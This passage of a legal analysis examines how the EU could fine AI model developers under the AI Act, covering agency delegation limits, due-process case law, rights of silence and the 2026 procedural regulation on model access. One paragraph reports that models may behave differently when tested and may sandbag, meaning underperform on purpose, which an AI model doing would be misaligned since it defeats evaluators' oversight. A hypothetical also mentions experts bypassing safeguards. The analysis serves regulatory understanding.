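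Commentators disagreed about the judgment. The *Comment on Case C-270/12 UK v. Council and Parliament* (2015) welcomed the greater flexibility because the EU relied heavily on agencies. *The European Court of Justice selling us short* found the judgment disappointing, partly because it was brief and didn't fully engage with the Advocate General's arguments.

For an AI agency, the most useful part of the judgment is how much discretion the Court allowed. ESMA needs considerable discretion to decide whether short selling threatens a market's stability and whether a ban would do more harm than good. The Court accepted this because the legislators had specified when ESMA could act and what it had to consider. But ESMA's bans were temporary and a last resort, whereas a fine for past conduct is neither, so the judgment supports an agency's fining power only by analogy.

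### Who answers for a discretionary decision

The Court returned to *Meroni* in the *Banco Popular* case (C-551/22 P, 2024). The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had adopted a plan for the Spanish bank Banco Popular on 7 June 2017, and the Commission had endorsed it the same day. Two investors sued the Board. The General Court accepted that they could, but the Court of Justice held that they should have sued the Commission, because the Board's plan had no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it.

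This endorsement differed from the High Authority's right of refusal in *Meroni*. The Commission had 24 hours to object to the discretionary parts of the plan, and if it did, the Board had eight hours to change them as the Commission required. The Commission and the Council could therefore replace the Board's assessment with their own. In its summary of the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union stresses that these choices involved balancing financial stability, national budgets and the interests of shareholders and creditors. The Court also found that *Meroni* depends only on the breadth of an agency's discretion, regardless of whether the agency makes general rules or individual decisions. An AI agency therefore couldn't escape *Meroni* merely because each fine concerned a single company.

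The Grand Chamber, the Court's formation for its most important cases, qualified this ruling in *ABLV Bank* (C-602/22 P, 2025). The Board had decided not to adopt a plan for a failing Latvian bank, and the bank argued that the Board had no power to make that decision. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest December 2025* (2026), the Court allowed the Board to decide alone because the Board only had to determine whether set conditions were met, without choosing what to do about the bank. The Board's decision also imposed no concrete measures and committed no money.

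The Single Resolution Board welcomed the confirmation that it could take such decisions without another institution's endorsement. An AI agency could rely on the first reason if its law defined breaches precisely. The second reason would count against it, because a fine is a concrete measure.

### How ESMA fines a company

The EU's regulation on credit rating agencies leaves ESMA much less freedom than Article 101 leaves the Commission. ESMA can fine a rating agency only for an infringement listed in Annex III of the regulation, and only if the agency acted intentionally or negligently. Each infringement has a basic amount within a fixed range, which runs from €500,000 to €750,000 for the most serious group. Firms with turnover below €10 million start at the lower end, and those above €50 million at the higher end.

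ESMA then adjusts the basic amount using coefficients in the regulation. If *B* is the basic amount, *a* is each aggravating coefficient (above 1) and *m* is each mitigating coefficient (below 1), then:

fine = *B* × [1 + Σ(*a* − 1) − Σ(1 − *m*)]

Suppose a small rating agency with an annual turnover of €5 million commits an infringement with a basic amount of €500,000. The breach lasted more than six months, so a coefficient of 1.5 adds €250,000. The agency voluntarily took steps to prevent a repeat, so a coefficient of 0.6 subtracts €200,000. The fine is €550,000, below the ceiling of 20% of annual turnover, here €1 million. If the agency had profited from the breach, the fine would have to be at least as large as the profit.

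ESMA also separates investigation from decision. When its supervisors find serious signs of an infringement, ESMA appoints an independent investigating officer who has had no part in supervising or registering the firm. The officer can demand documents and question people, and must let the firm comment on the findings before sending the file to ESMA's Board of Supervisors. The Board, whose voting members are the heads of the national financial regulators, decides whether to impose a fine.

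The case against Moody's German subsidiary followed this procedure. ESMA's supervisors reported their suspicions on 16 December 2024, and ESMA appointed an investigating officer the same day, according to its *Decision of the Board of Supervisors to adopt supervisory measures* (2026). The Board found four negligent infringements and set a total fine of €2,145,000. ESMA's *Public Notice Moody’s Deutschland GmbH* (2026) lists one of them as a failure to send ESMA up-to-date rating information. The breaches concerned data that Moody's reported to ESMA, not the quality of its ratings, according to GRC Report's *ESMA Fines Moody’s Germany €2.145 Million Over Reporting Failures*. ESMA (2026) announced the fine on 2 July, more than 18 months after appointing the officer.

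A company can challenge an ESMA fine before a Board of Appeal, which ESMA shares with the EU's banking and insurance authorities, and then before the EU courts. The Board can't set a new fine, but it can send the case back to ESMA, whose new decision must follow the Board's ruling. In 2018, for example, ESMA fined five Nordic banks €495,000 each for issuing credit ratings without authorisation. The Board agreed that the banks had broken the rules but found that they hadn't been negligent, so ESMA withdrew the fines. A model developer fined by the Commission has no equivalent board to appeal to and must go straight to the General Court.

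The EU has extended ESMA's powers beyond credit rating agencies. In February 2026 ESMA fined REGIS-TR, a company that stores records of financial trades, €1,374,000 for failings that included weak protection of confidential information, according to ESMA's *Sanctions and Enforcement*. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on fees and fines for ESG rating providers* (2026) reports that in July the EU published procedural rules for fines and periodic penalty payments on firms that rate companies' environmental and social performance. This suggests that legislators regard agency fines as an ordinary tool of financial regulation.

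These fines would be far too small for the largest model developers. Under ESMA's scale, the fine for a company of Alphabet's size would start at no more than €750,000 for each infringement, while the maximum under Article 101 would be above €9 billion. Fixed amounts help an agency satisfy *Meroni*, but the fines would need to be much higher, or linked to turnover, to deter a company that large.

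### The Anti-Money Laundering Authority

The EU's newest fining agency, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt, deals with part of this problem. It began work in 2025 under Regulation (EU) 2024/1620, which also rests on Article 114. From 2028 it will directly supervise up to 40 financial companies and groups that operate across borders and present a high risk of money laundering. It had therefore fined none of them by December 2026.

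Like ESMA, the authority can punish only breaches of listed requirements, and it must apply set ranges and coefficients. But its ranges depend partly on turnover, and a fine can reach 10% of a company's annual turnover. An independent team inside the authority investigates, and a small executive board of full-time members decides. A board like this would suit AI enforcement better than ESMA's Board of Supervisors, because the heads of national regulators who sit on ESMA's board have other jobs and may feel pressure to protect companies from their own countries.

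| | ESMA (rating agencies) | Anti-Money Laundering Authority | Commission (Article 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishable breaches | Listed | Listed | "Relevant provisions", not listed |
| Starting amount | Fixed ranges in euros | Ranges linked partly to turnover | None |
| Adjustments | Set coefficients | Set coefficients | General factors, such as gravity and duration |
| Ceiling | 20% of turnover | 10% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

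### Why Meroni doesn't block fines today

*Meroni* limits the powers that can be delegated to a separate body, but the AI Office is part of the Commission. Although Article 75c names the Office as the decision-maker, references to the Office in the Act mean the Commission. A company that relied on *Meroni* to challenge a fine over an AI system would therefore almost certainly lose.

The wording could still create a legal problem if the Commission took it literally. The commissioners decide collectively and may delegate only measures of management or administration to officials. In *Commission v BASF* (C-137/92 P, 1994), a cartel case, the Court held that the commissioners themselves must adopt both a decision finding an infringement and the reasons for it. A fine approved only by the head of the AI Office would therefore be open to annulment. The Commission can easily avoid this by having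 the commissioners adopt every fine.

The Commission's power to appoint outside experts to test a model creates a less obvious risk under *Meroni*. If a private testing company concluded that a developer had left a serious cyberattack risk in place, and the Commission fined the developer without checking that conclusion, it would resemble the High Authority, which enforced sums that private bodies had worked out. To avoid this, the Commission should examine the evidence itself, respond to the developer's objections and explain why it accepts the experts' view.

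### What an AI agency could decide alone

An independent AI agency would have to satisfy *Meroni* directly. Whether it could depends on which duty was breached, because some of the Act's duties are easy to check and others require a judgement about acceptable risk.

| Decision | Discretion involved | Could an agency decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for publishing no training summary | Little | Very probably |
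| Fine for missing the two-week deadline to report a model above the computing threshold | Little | Very probably |
| Fine for refusing to answer an information request | Some, in deciding what information is necessary | Probably |
| Fine for inadequate reduction of systemic risk | Considerable | Only with detailed criteria in the law |
| Withdrawal of a widely used model | Wide | Probably not |

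Systemic risk is the hard case because an agency would have to decide, for example, how likely a model was to help someone build a biological weapon and whether the developer's safeguards were good enough. Stricter safeguards might block legitimate research or delay useful products. Weighing safety against innovation and access looks much like the balancing of interests in *Banco Popular*, which the Court reserved for the Commission and the Council.

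Supporters of an agency could answer that assessing a model is mainly a technical task. The short-selling judgment helps their case, because the Court noted that ESMA's field required specific technical and professional expertise. They could also argue that the legislators have already made the main policy choice by requiring developers to reduce systemic risk, leaving the agency to check whether a developer has done so. This argument would be stronger if the law specified which tests developers must run and which results count as a breach.

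Such criteria would be hard to write and might soon be out of date. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act assumes AI systems have fairly stable risks, and that this assumption is fragile for AI agents, which pursue goals over long sequences of actions with little human supervision. An agency with a short, precise list of infringements might be unable to punish a new kind of dangerous behaviour, but if the list covered anything that might go wrong, a court could find that the agency had too much discretion. ESMA can work from a list more easily because regulators can anticipate most of the ways a rating agency might misreport its data.

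The legislators therefore couldn't give this power to an agency simply by replacing "Commission" with the agency's name in Article 101. The Commission may be able to exercise the broad discretion the article allows, but an agency would need rules closer to those for ESMA or the Anti-Money Laundering Authority.

### Proposals for an independent agency

In June 2023, the European Parliament's negotiating position on the AI Act proposed an "AI Office", an independent EU body with legal personality and a seat in Brussels. The office would have advised national authorities, coordinated joint investigations and monitored foundation models, but national authorities would have imposed the fines. This limited role would have avoided most *Meroni* problems but left the office dependent on those authorities to punish a developer. The final Act kept the name but did not make the office an independent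 body.

Novelli and colleagues preferred the mixed structure, in which a Commission department would work alongside one or more agencies. They thought this most likely to balance the Commission's control against the distance that an agency provides. They also suggested that bodies enforcing the AI Act might become the core of wider "digital agencies", combining expertise on several digital laws.

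A digital agency of that kind would have practical appeal, because the same large companies face investigations under the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. But it would also have more discretion, because enforcing the rules on online platforms can require judgements about disinformation or risks to elections, which are at least as political as judgements about AI safety. A single digital enforcer would therefore be harder to defend under *Meroni* than an agency limited to AI models.

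Supporters of reform can raise the issue again when the Commission evaluates the AI Office, which Article 112 of the Act requires it to do by August 2028. The evaluation must consider whether to "upgrade" the Office and strengthen its enforcement powers. The Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission may be reluctant to give its work to an independent agency. Parliament and the Council could press for such an agency, but only the Commission can formally propose the law.

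The design most likely to survive in court would divide the work between an agency and the Commission. The agency would investigate all breaches and, on its own, impose fines for those that are easy to define, such as missing documents, late notifications and refusals to cooperate. The law would list these breaches and set turnover-based ranges for the fines, and an appeal board with technical expertise would hear challenges before they went to the EU courts. For inadequate control of systemic risk, or the withdrawal of a model, the agency would draft a decision for the Commission. The Commission would need the power to change the agency's assessment, because a right only to accept or reject it might repeat the flaw in *Meroni*.

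That design would make enforcement least independent when political pressure is likely to be strongest. A government that wanted to protect its leading AI company could still lobby the Commission before it approved a large fine. The legislators could reduce this risk by requiring the Commission to publish the agency's recommendation and explain any departure from it. Full independence would probably require a treaty change to create a body with its own fining power, like that of the European Central Bank under Article 132. Every member state would have to ratify the change.

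## Competition fines: what due process requires when one body investigates and punishes

The Commission investigates model developers, decides whether they have broken the law and sets their fines. It has combined these roles in competition cases since the 1960s, and companies have long complained that a prosecutor shouldn't also be the judge. The European courts have accepted the arrangement as long as an independent court can review the whole decision afterwards. A developer fined under Article 101 of the AI Act would have little chance of overturning the fine merely because one institution had investigated and punished it. It would do better to argue that the Commission hadn't proved its case, or that the duty was too vague to support a penalty.

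### Why large fines count as criminal

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles anyone facing a "criminal charge" to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. Governments can't avoid this by calling a penalty administrative. Since *Engel* (1976), a case about disciplinary penalties for Dutch soldiers, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has looked at:

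- how national law classifies the offence;
- the nature of the offence;
- the nature and severity of the penalty the person risks.

The label in national law matters little. Either of the other criteria can be enough alone, and the court weighs them together if neither gives a clear answer. Even a very small fine can count as criminal. Baker & McKenzie (2012), a law firm, traces this to *Öztürk* (1984), which concerned a small fine for a driving offence. There, it was enough that the rule was general and that the penalty was meant to deter and punish. The firm also cites a later case in which a €3 penalty was serious enough.

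Fines under Article 101 almost certainly count as criminal in this sense. They punish past conduct, they must be "dissuasive", and they can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The Strasbourg court has also applied the criminal guarantees to French regulators of banks and financial markets, whose rules bind a single industry. That weakens any argument by the Commission that fines under the rules on AI models are not criminal because those rules, unlike traffic rules, bind only a few specialised companies.

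Classifying a fine as criminal gives a developer the presumption of innocence and protection against double punishment, but it doesn't turn the Commission's procedure into a criminal trial. In *Jussila* (2006), a case about a Finnish tax surcharge, the European Court of Human Rights held that criminal-law guarantees need not apply in their full strictness to penalties outside the "hard core" of criminal law.

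The Convention doesn't bind the Commission directly, because the EU hasn't joined it. A developer would rely instead on Article 47 of the Charter, which protects the same right to a fair hearing. The Charter requires the EU courts to give such shared rights the same meaning they have under the Convention, so the Strasbourg judgments still matter.

### Menarini: a regulator may punish if a court can review the whole decision

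The leading judgment on regulators' fines is the European Court of Human Rights' *A. Menarini Diagnostics S.R.L. c. Italie* (2011). In 2001 the Italian competition authority began investigating Menarini, which sold diabetes tests, and four other pharmaceutical companies. Two years later the authority fined Menarini €6 million for fixing prices and sharing out the market, and said that the penalty should deter every pharmaceutical company.

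Menarini complained that no court had properly re-examined the case. The administrative court that heard its first appeal had called its own review of the authority's technical assessments "weak". The judges could check that the assessments were logical and coherent, but could not replace them with their own. They admitted that this made the company's defence less effective. Two higher courts left the fine in place.

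The Strasbourg court held that the fine was criminal because of its size and purpose. It also held that an administrative authority may impose such a penalty without meeting the standards of Article 6, provided that the company can go to a court with "full jurisdiction". Such a court must be able to examine every relevant question of fact and law and overturn the decision on any of them. By six votes to one, the judges found that the Italian courts had met this standard because they had considered the evidence, checked the authority's technical assessments and could have replaced the fine.

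Judge Pinto de Albuquerque dissented. He relied on Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, which had divided the authority's reasoning into four steps: establishing the facts, working out what a broad legal concept means in the particular market, comparing the facts with that concept, and setting the penalty. The Italian courts fully reviewed the facts and the penalty, but checked the two middle steps only for coherence. In his view, this left the core of the verdict to the authority. He also noted that the first court's judgment cited the authority's decision more than 60 times, and the Council of State's judgment more than 40 times. He took this as a sign that the judges had simply repeated the authority's reasoning.

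The dissent's argument is stronger than the lopsided vote suggests. Judge Sajó, who voted with the majority, agreed with the dissent about how to assess a court's review. He disagreed only on the facts, because he thought the Council of State had examined the merits while using language that implied it hadn't. A company that relies on *Menarini* therefore has to show how the court treated its arguments, since a deferential phrase in the judgment may not be enough.

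### Investigator and judge in one institution

A developer could argue that *Menarini* allows only an independent regulator to both investigate and punish. The Italian authority in that case was legally independent of the government, whereas the Commission is led by politicians and promotes the European AI industry as well as regulating it.

The judgment doesn't support that reading, because it assumes that the authority falls short of Article 6 and relies on the court to make up for it. The Court of Justice took the same approach to the Commission in *Schindler* (C-501/11 P, 2013), with what Competition Policy International calls "essentially the same reasoning". The UK Human Rights Blog's *European Commission fines and their compliance with Article 6* (2013) reports that Schindler, a lift manufacturer contesting a €143 million cartel fine, argued that penalties of this size required the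 full guarantees of a criminal trial and that the General Court should have heard live witnesses. The Court of Justice dismissed the witness argument as theoretical, because Schindler had neither disputed the facts in the Commission's written charges nor asked the General Court to hear anyone. A developer that wants to question the Commission's technical experts in court should therefore specifically ask the court to hear them.

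Before a case reaches court, Article 41 of the Charter requires the Commission to act impartially. In *Ziegler* (C-439/11 P, 2013), a removals company complained that the Commission had punished a cartel that affected the Commission's own spending on removals. The Court held that this interest alone didn't show a lack of impartiality. An American developer that accused the Commission of favouring European rivals would likewise need evidence of bias in its own case.

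Officials who have spent a year building a case may be reluctant to drop it. ESMA uses an independent investigating officer to address this, but neither the Commission's procedural regulation nor the courts require such separation. The Commission could still have officials from outside the case team test the evidence, as its competition department does in some cases. This would take few extra resources and might prevent weak cases from reaching a decision.

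Judicial review also comes late. Chalkor, a Greek manufacturer of copper tubes, waited more than seven years after its fine for a final judgment. Delay is tolerable for a fine because the Commission must repay the money with interest if the company wins. It's much harder to defend for an order to withdraw a model, since the developer could lose its customers before the court ruled. The developer would have to ask the General Court to suspend the order in the meantime, which the court does only if the harm would be serious and irreparable.

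### KME and Chalkor: whether the EU courts review enough

Ten weeks after *Menarini*, the Court of Justice ruled on whether the EU's own system met the standard. The Commission had fined companies in the KME group €39.81 million over a cartel in industrial copper tubes and €67.08 million over another in plumbing tubes, and had fined Chalkor €9.16 million for its part in the plumbing cartel (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the judgments of the General Court*, 2011).

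Chalkor's fine shows how many judgements go into a single figure. The Commission started at €9.8 million, added 10% because Chalkor had taken part for a year, and subtracted 15% for cooperation. The General Court cut the fine by another 10% because Chalkor had joined only one of the cartel's three branches and the Commission hadn't considered whether this made its conduct less serious.

The companies argued that the General Court had still deferred too much. That court had said it would look only for a "manifest error" where the Commission had discretion. *Constitutionalizing Comprehensively Tailored Judicial Review in EU Competition Law* (Van Cleynenbreugel, 2012) reports that Advocate General Sharpston had "little difficulty" classifying the fines as criminal. She thought the EU courts had sufficient powers in theory, but that merely mentioning those powers didn't prove a court had used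 them properly.

In *Chalkor AE Epexergasias Metallon v European Commission* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union avoided calling competition fines criminal and relied only on Article 47 of the Charter. It held that judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it supports the conclusion. They can't use the Commission's discretion to skip "an in-depth review of the law and of the facts". The Court held that this review, together with the power to change the amount of the fine, satisfied the Charter.

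The companies still lost. The Court of Justice disregarded the General Court's "abstract and declaratory" description of its role and looked at how it had actually dealt with the companies' arguments, much as Judge Sajó had in *Menarini*. This approach is reasonable, but it makes excessive deference hard to prove. If a court states a lenient standard and then briefly agrees with the Commission, the company can't easily tell whether the judges examined the evidence or simply trusted the Commission.

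The Court also held that judges don't have to reinvestigate the whole case. The Commission must prove the infringement, but the company must identify what is wrong with the decision and support its objections with evidence. For an AI developer, that would usually mean bringing its own test results and experts.

Critics doubted that this settled the matter. Bronckers and Vallery observe that lawyers have long questioned whether a system that gives the authority so much discretion allows a fair trial. Geradin and Petit blame the legal tests as well as the judges. They argue that the rules on dominant companies give the Commission so much freedom that such companies find it "almost impossible" to overturn a decision, however carefully a court reviews it.

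Later cases weaken that criticism. In 2022 the General Court annulled a €1.06 billion fine on the chipmaker Intel after finding serious gaps in the Commission's economic analysis, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024. The General Court also annulled a €997 million fine on Qualcomm, another chipmaker, partly because the Commission had failed to record interviews properly. So EU judges can examine complex evidence and are willing to annul very large fines. But they had decades of experience with competition economics when they decided these cases, and they have none with evaluations of AI models.

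### What full review would mean for a dispute about systemic risk

Article 101(5) gives the EU courts unlimited jurisdiction over fines on model developers. Despite its name, this power covers only the amount of the fine. A court can replace a €40 million fine with one of €10 million, or of €50 million, even if the Commission made no legal error in calculating it. Increases are rare, but in 2007 the General Court slightly raised a cartel fine on the chemicals company BASF.

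The court reviews both the finding of a breach and an order to withdraw a model under its ordinary power to check legality. It can annul either one but can't replace it with a different one. Mishcon de Reya's text of recital 169 confirms that all Commission decisions under the Act are open to review, but it mentions unlimited jurisdiction only for penalties.

Suppose the Commission fines a developer €40 million for doing too little to stop its model from helping with cyberattacks. The developer's tests show that its safeguards block almost every harmful request. The Commission's experts have found a way around them. The four steps that Judge Pinto de Albuquerque discussed show where the judges would have to look:

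| Step | What the Commission decides | What the court should examine |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | What the experts tried and what the model produced | Whether the records are accurate and the experts tested the version on the market |
| Meaning of the duty | How much protection Article 55 requires | Its own interpretation of the law |
| Application | Whether these safeguards were inadequate | Whether all the evidence, including the developer's tests, supports that conclusion |
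| Penalty | €40 million | Its own view of the right amount |

The third step would be the hardest. Judges can ask whether the experts' method would be available to an ordinary criminal, how often it worked, and whether the same help was already on the internet, all without knowing how to train a model. They can also appoint their own expert, although the EU courts seldom do.

Even after such an examination, two competent laboratories testing the same model might disagree about how much it helps an attacker. The Commission could argue that legislators trusted it to make this assessment, and that judges without technical training shouldn't overrule it. That is a good reason to leave safety policy to the Commission, but it is weak support for upholding a fine when the evidence is doubtful.

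The presumption of innocence applies to competition fines. In *E.ON Energie* (C-89/11 P, 2012), which concerned a €38 million fine for breaking a seal during an inspection, the Court of Justice confirmed that judges must give the company the benefit of any remaining doubt. If, after full review, the developer's assessment remains as plausible as the Commission's, the court should annul the fine.

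An order to reduce the risk differs from a fine because it is meant to protect the public from possible future harm. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act gives the Commission discretion over whether to intervene against a model with systemic risk after a serious incident. Judges could reasonably defer more to the Commission when it orders an extra safeguard on uncertain evidence than when it punishes the developer for omitting it.

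### Questions a developer may refuse to answer

A developer holds most of the evidence about its own models, so the Commission will depend heavily on requests for information under Article 91. The main limit on these requests comes from *Orkem* (374/87, 1989). The Commission was investigating a suspected plastics cartel and ordered Orkem, a French chemicals company, to answer questions. The Court of Justice held that a company must hand over existing documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers help to prove a case against it, but that the Commission can't force it to admit the infringement. The Court upheld questions about who had attended the producers' meetings and struck out those that would have made Orkem confess to fixing prices.

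Individuals have stronger protection. *DB v Consob* (C-481/19, 2021) concerned a man whom the Italian financial regulator had fined €300,000 for insider trading and another €50,000 for failing to cooperate, according to Agence Europe's *EU law allows natural person accused of insider trading to remain silent*. Lonardo's *The Veiled Irreverence of the Italian Constitutional Court* describes the case as the first in which the Court of Justice considered the right to silence of an individual facing administrative penalties of a criminal nature. The Court held that individuals may stay silent if their answers could establish their liability for such a penalty or for a crime. The right covers plain facts as well as confessions. It doesn't excuse forms of non-cooperation such as failing to attend a hearing or using delaying tactics, according to the Court's *Natural persons who are subject to an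 administrative investigation for insider dealing* (2021).

The Court refused to apply its company case law to individuals, as eucrim's *CJEU delivers landmark judgment on right to silence in administrative punitive proceedings* explains. A note by the law firm Elvinger Hoss, *Right to silence for individuals charged with market abuse offences*, concludes that the right "does not protect legal entities". This is true of the broad right to silence, but companies keep the narrower protection from *Orkem*.

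For a model developer, the line would probably run as follows:

| Request | Must a company answer? | Could an individual stay silent? |
|---|---|---|
| Send the safety tests you ran before release | Yes | Less clear, because the documents already exist |
| When did you learn that users could bypass the safeguard? | Yes, because it asks for a fact | Yes, if the answer could lead to a penalty |
| Why did you fail to assess this risk adequately? | No, because it assumes a breach | Yes |

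The last column could apply in practice. The Act allows a provider to be a natural person, so someone who releases a model under their own name could rely on *DB v Consob*. Employees can't be fined under Article 101 for their company's breach, but an engineer whose answers might expose them to prosecution under national computer-crime law could also claim the right to silence.

Treating companies differently from individuals is open to criticism. If a fine of several hundred million euros is criminal, it seems odd to make the accused supply the facts that prove the offence. Fernandes, Gallo and Nato, in *Stocktaking on the principle of nemo tenetur in the case law*, ask whether the right to silence now exists in two versions. The best defence is that a right to silence protects a person's dignity and freedom from pressure, which matter less for a company, and that the Commission couldn't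 supervise a model if its developer could refuse to say how it had tested it.

The AI Act raises the problem of self-incrimination more sharply than competition law does. Cartel members don't have to report their meetings, but developers of models with systemic risk must document their risk assessments and report serious incidents. A frank report could become the first evidence against the developer that filed it. The Commission can reply that companies accept such duties when they enter a regulated market, as pharmaceutical and aviation companies do. It should still treat prompt and honest reporting as a reason to reduce a fine, or developers will have an incentive to investigate less and write less down.

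The procedural regulation doesn't mention self-incrimination, so developers must rely on the Charter and the case law. A developer that considers a question improper should answer the rest of the request and explain why it won't answer that question, but it risks a fine if it is wrong.

### Punishing breaches of broadly worded duties

Under Article 49 of the Charter, the law must define an offence clearly enough for people to know in advance what they may be punished for. Some of the Act's duties easily meet this standard, such as the duty to publish a training summary, because a developer knows whether it has done so. But Article 55 requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, provide "adequate" cybersecurity and evaluate their models by methods that reflect the state of the art. A developer cannot tell from these phrases how much testing is enough.

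Menarini made a similar complaint about Italian competition law, arguing that the authority defined the offence while judging the case. The Strasbourg court upheld the fine without discussing the point separately. Both European courts generally accept broad wording if a company can work out its meaning with legal advice, and they expect professionals to take special care over the risks of their business. In *Cantoni* (1996), the Strasbourg court upheld a French supermarket manager's conviction for selling products reserved for pharmacists. The definition of a medicine was vague, but the court held that he could have taken advice.

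Large AI developers can afford excellent lawyers, but those lawyers have little precedent to rely on. Although courts have spent decades clarifying what counts as a cartel, by early December 2026 neither a court nor the Commission had decided what counts as adequate mitigation of systemic risk. The speed of technical change justifies the requirement's general wording, but the first developer to apply it still has to guess what it means.

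The Code of Practice fills part of the gap, but a voluntary code can't create an offence. In *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Martin Ebers argued that the code's third draft went beyond the Act. For example, it required outside experts to assess models with systemic risk before release, whereas Article 55 requires only that the developer evaluate them. He also objected that about 1,000 stakeholders had drafted the text without clear procedural rules, even though it would shape how the Commission enforced the law.

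His objection to outside assessment remains relevant because the final code still provides for such assessment, with exceptions. Suppose Meta, which hasn't signed the code, tests a model thoroughly with its own staff. The Commission can't fine Meta merely for not hiring outside assessors. It must prove that the testing fell short of what Article 55 requires. It could cite the code as evidence of industry good practice, and Meta could answer with evidence that its own method worked equally well.

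It's less clear how far the code protects companies that follow it. The final Act attaches no presumption of conformity to codes, as the Future of Life Institute points out, although Ebers wrote that compliance with an approved code would create one. Even so, a court would be unlikely to find a developer negligent if it had carefully followed a code that the Commission itself had assessed as adequate.

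Companies that have not signed the code have less to rely on. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry questioned how voluntary the code was, given the favourable treatment promised to signatories. The Commission can defend that treatment as a matter of priorities, since checking a company against a known set of measures takes less work. Its defence would be weaker if it treated a refusal to sign as evidence of a breach.

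The Commission could avoid much of this difficulty by choosing its early cases carefully. A developer that did no risk assessment at all, or ignored a danger its own staff had identified, couldn't plausibly claim that the law was unclear. For closer cases, competition law offers a cautious precedent. In 2014 the Commission found that Motorola had abused its dominant position by seeking an injunction over a standard-essential patent, but imposed no fine, because the EU courts hadn't yet ruled on the question and national courts disagreed. The EU courts don't require such restraint. In *AstraZeneca* (C-457/10 P, 2012), the Court of Justice upheld a fine for a new kind of abuse because the company must have known that its conduct was seriously wrong. A developer that had honestly tried to meet an unsettled safety standard would have a much better case for leniency.

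## The 2026 procedural regulation: how a fining case against a model developer runs

Article 101 only outlines a fining case: preliminary findings, a chance to respond and a decision. It leaves the rest to an implementing act, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1755. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August as the date the regulation entered into force, eight days after the power to fine began. The regulation covers only cases about models, and the safeguards for cases about AI systems are in Article 75d of the AI Act.

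Most of the regulation deals with deadlines, page limits and confidentiality, but Article 5(3) lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening a case. A court is more likely to reject this provision or read it narrowly than any other in the regulation.

### The draft and the responses to it

The Commission invited comments on a draft of the regulation from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Industry groups mostly wanted narrower access to models and stronger rights of defence. These groups included CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer and internet companies (*Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings*, 2026), and BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI.

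In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, supported the broad access powers and asked for more independent experts and for results to be published. In its *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026), the Actuarial Association of Europe welcomed a "well-structured procedural framework" and accepted that an implementing act left little room for substantive changes.

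The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) quoted much of the draft when it appeared. The final text differs from it in several ways:

| Point | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | 21 days |
| Length of the answer | 50 pages | 50 pages |
| Scope of model access | Long list of possible types | Similar list, but access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
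| Provider's logs of the Commission's testing | Commission may have them disabled and removed | Commission may have them disabled |
| Outside experts | No declaration of interests | Declaration required, and the provider may raise concerns |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Phrase deleted, but the list of grounds is still open-ended |
| Interim measures before a case opens | Yes | Yes |

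### Opening up the model

The regulation may first affect a developer when the Commission wants to test its model under Article 92. The Commission must adopt a decision specifying the technical means, components, conditions and deadline for access. It can also set minimum speeds, so a developer can't obstruct the tests with a slow connection.

Access may extend to the source code, the model weights (the numerical values that the model learned in training) and the servers that host the model. The Commission may also inspect and change the state of the system while interacting with the model.

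The argument for such deep access is that a model can behave differently when it detects a test. Uuk pointed to METR's April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR, which tests AI models, warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance by the model. Uuk also cited January 2026 academic research by Charnock and colleagues, which found that outside evaluators can usually only query a model and read its answers, without examining its internal workings.

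BSA replied that weights are a prime target for hostile states and organised crime, and that regulators elsewhere tell developers to guard them closely. It noted that the Code of Practice doesn't require signatories to give evaluators the weights. The concern is serious because a developer can't recall stolen weights, but it is mainly about where and how the tests take place. BSA suggested secure testing environments that leave the weights in the developer's custody, and the Commission could include that condition in its access decision.

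BSA also wanted to delete the reference to "all levels of access granted to employees", which CCIA Europe called a dangerous precedent. The final wording is, if anything, broader, since access "may include but is not limited to" those levels. Under a literal reading, the Commission could ask for access that no employee has. The new requirement that access be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives limits this, but AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had asked for the stricter "necessary and proportionate".

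Uuk wanted the regulation to cover versions of a model from before the developer added safeguards, because these versions show what the model could do if someone removed the safeguards. The final text doesn't mention them. The Commission could argue that such versions are among the "elements" it needs for the evaluation, but a developer could answer that an unreleased version isn't the model on the market.

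A developer that logs the Commission's tests can see the questions and adjust its model to pass. Without logs, though, it can't check that the testers used its code and weights only for the evaluation. CCIA Europe added that switching off logs may conflict with the developer's own cybersecurity duty under Article 55. The final text allows the Commission to demand that a developer switch off logging only "to the extent necessary", which leaves room for the jointly agreed logging protocol that BSA proposed.

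A developer may also be unable to provide everything the Commission requests. Many models run on another company's cloud servers, and an open model may run on thousands of machines that its developer does not control. BSA asked the Commission to limit infrastructure access to what the provider owns or controls, but the final text contains no such limit. A developer with no legal right to grant access to another company's data centre should still have a defence, because a fine requires intent or negligence.

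According to PPC Land, AI & Partners complained that developers had no way to contest the terms of access before complying. A developer can challenge the access decision in the General Court, but the deadline still applies unless the court agrees to suspend the decision. If the decision requires access to model weights, the developer could plausibly argue that complying would cause irreversible harm.

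### Who does the testing

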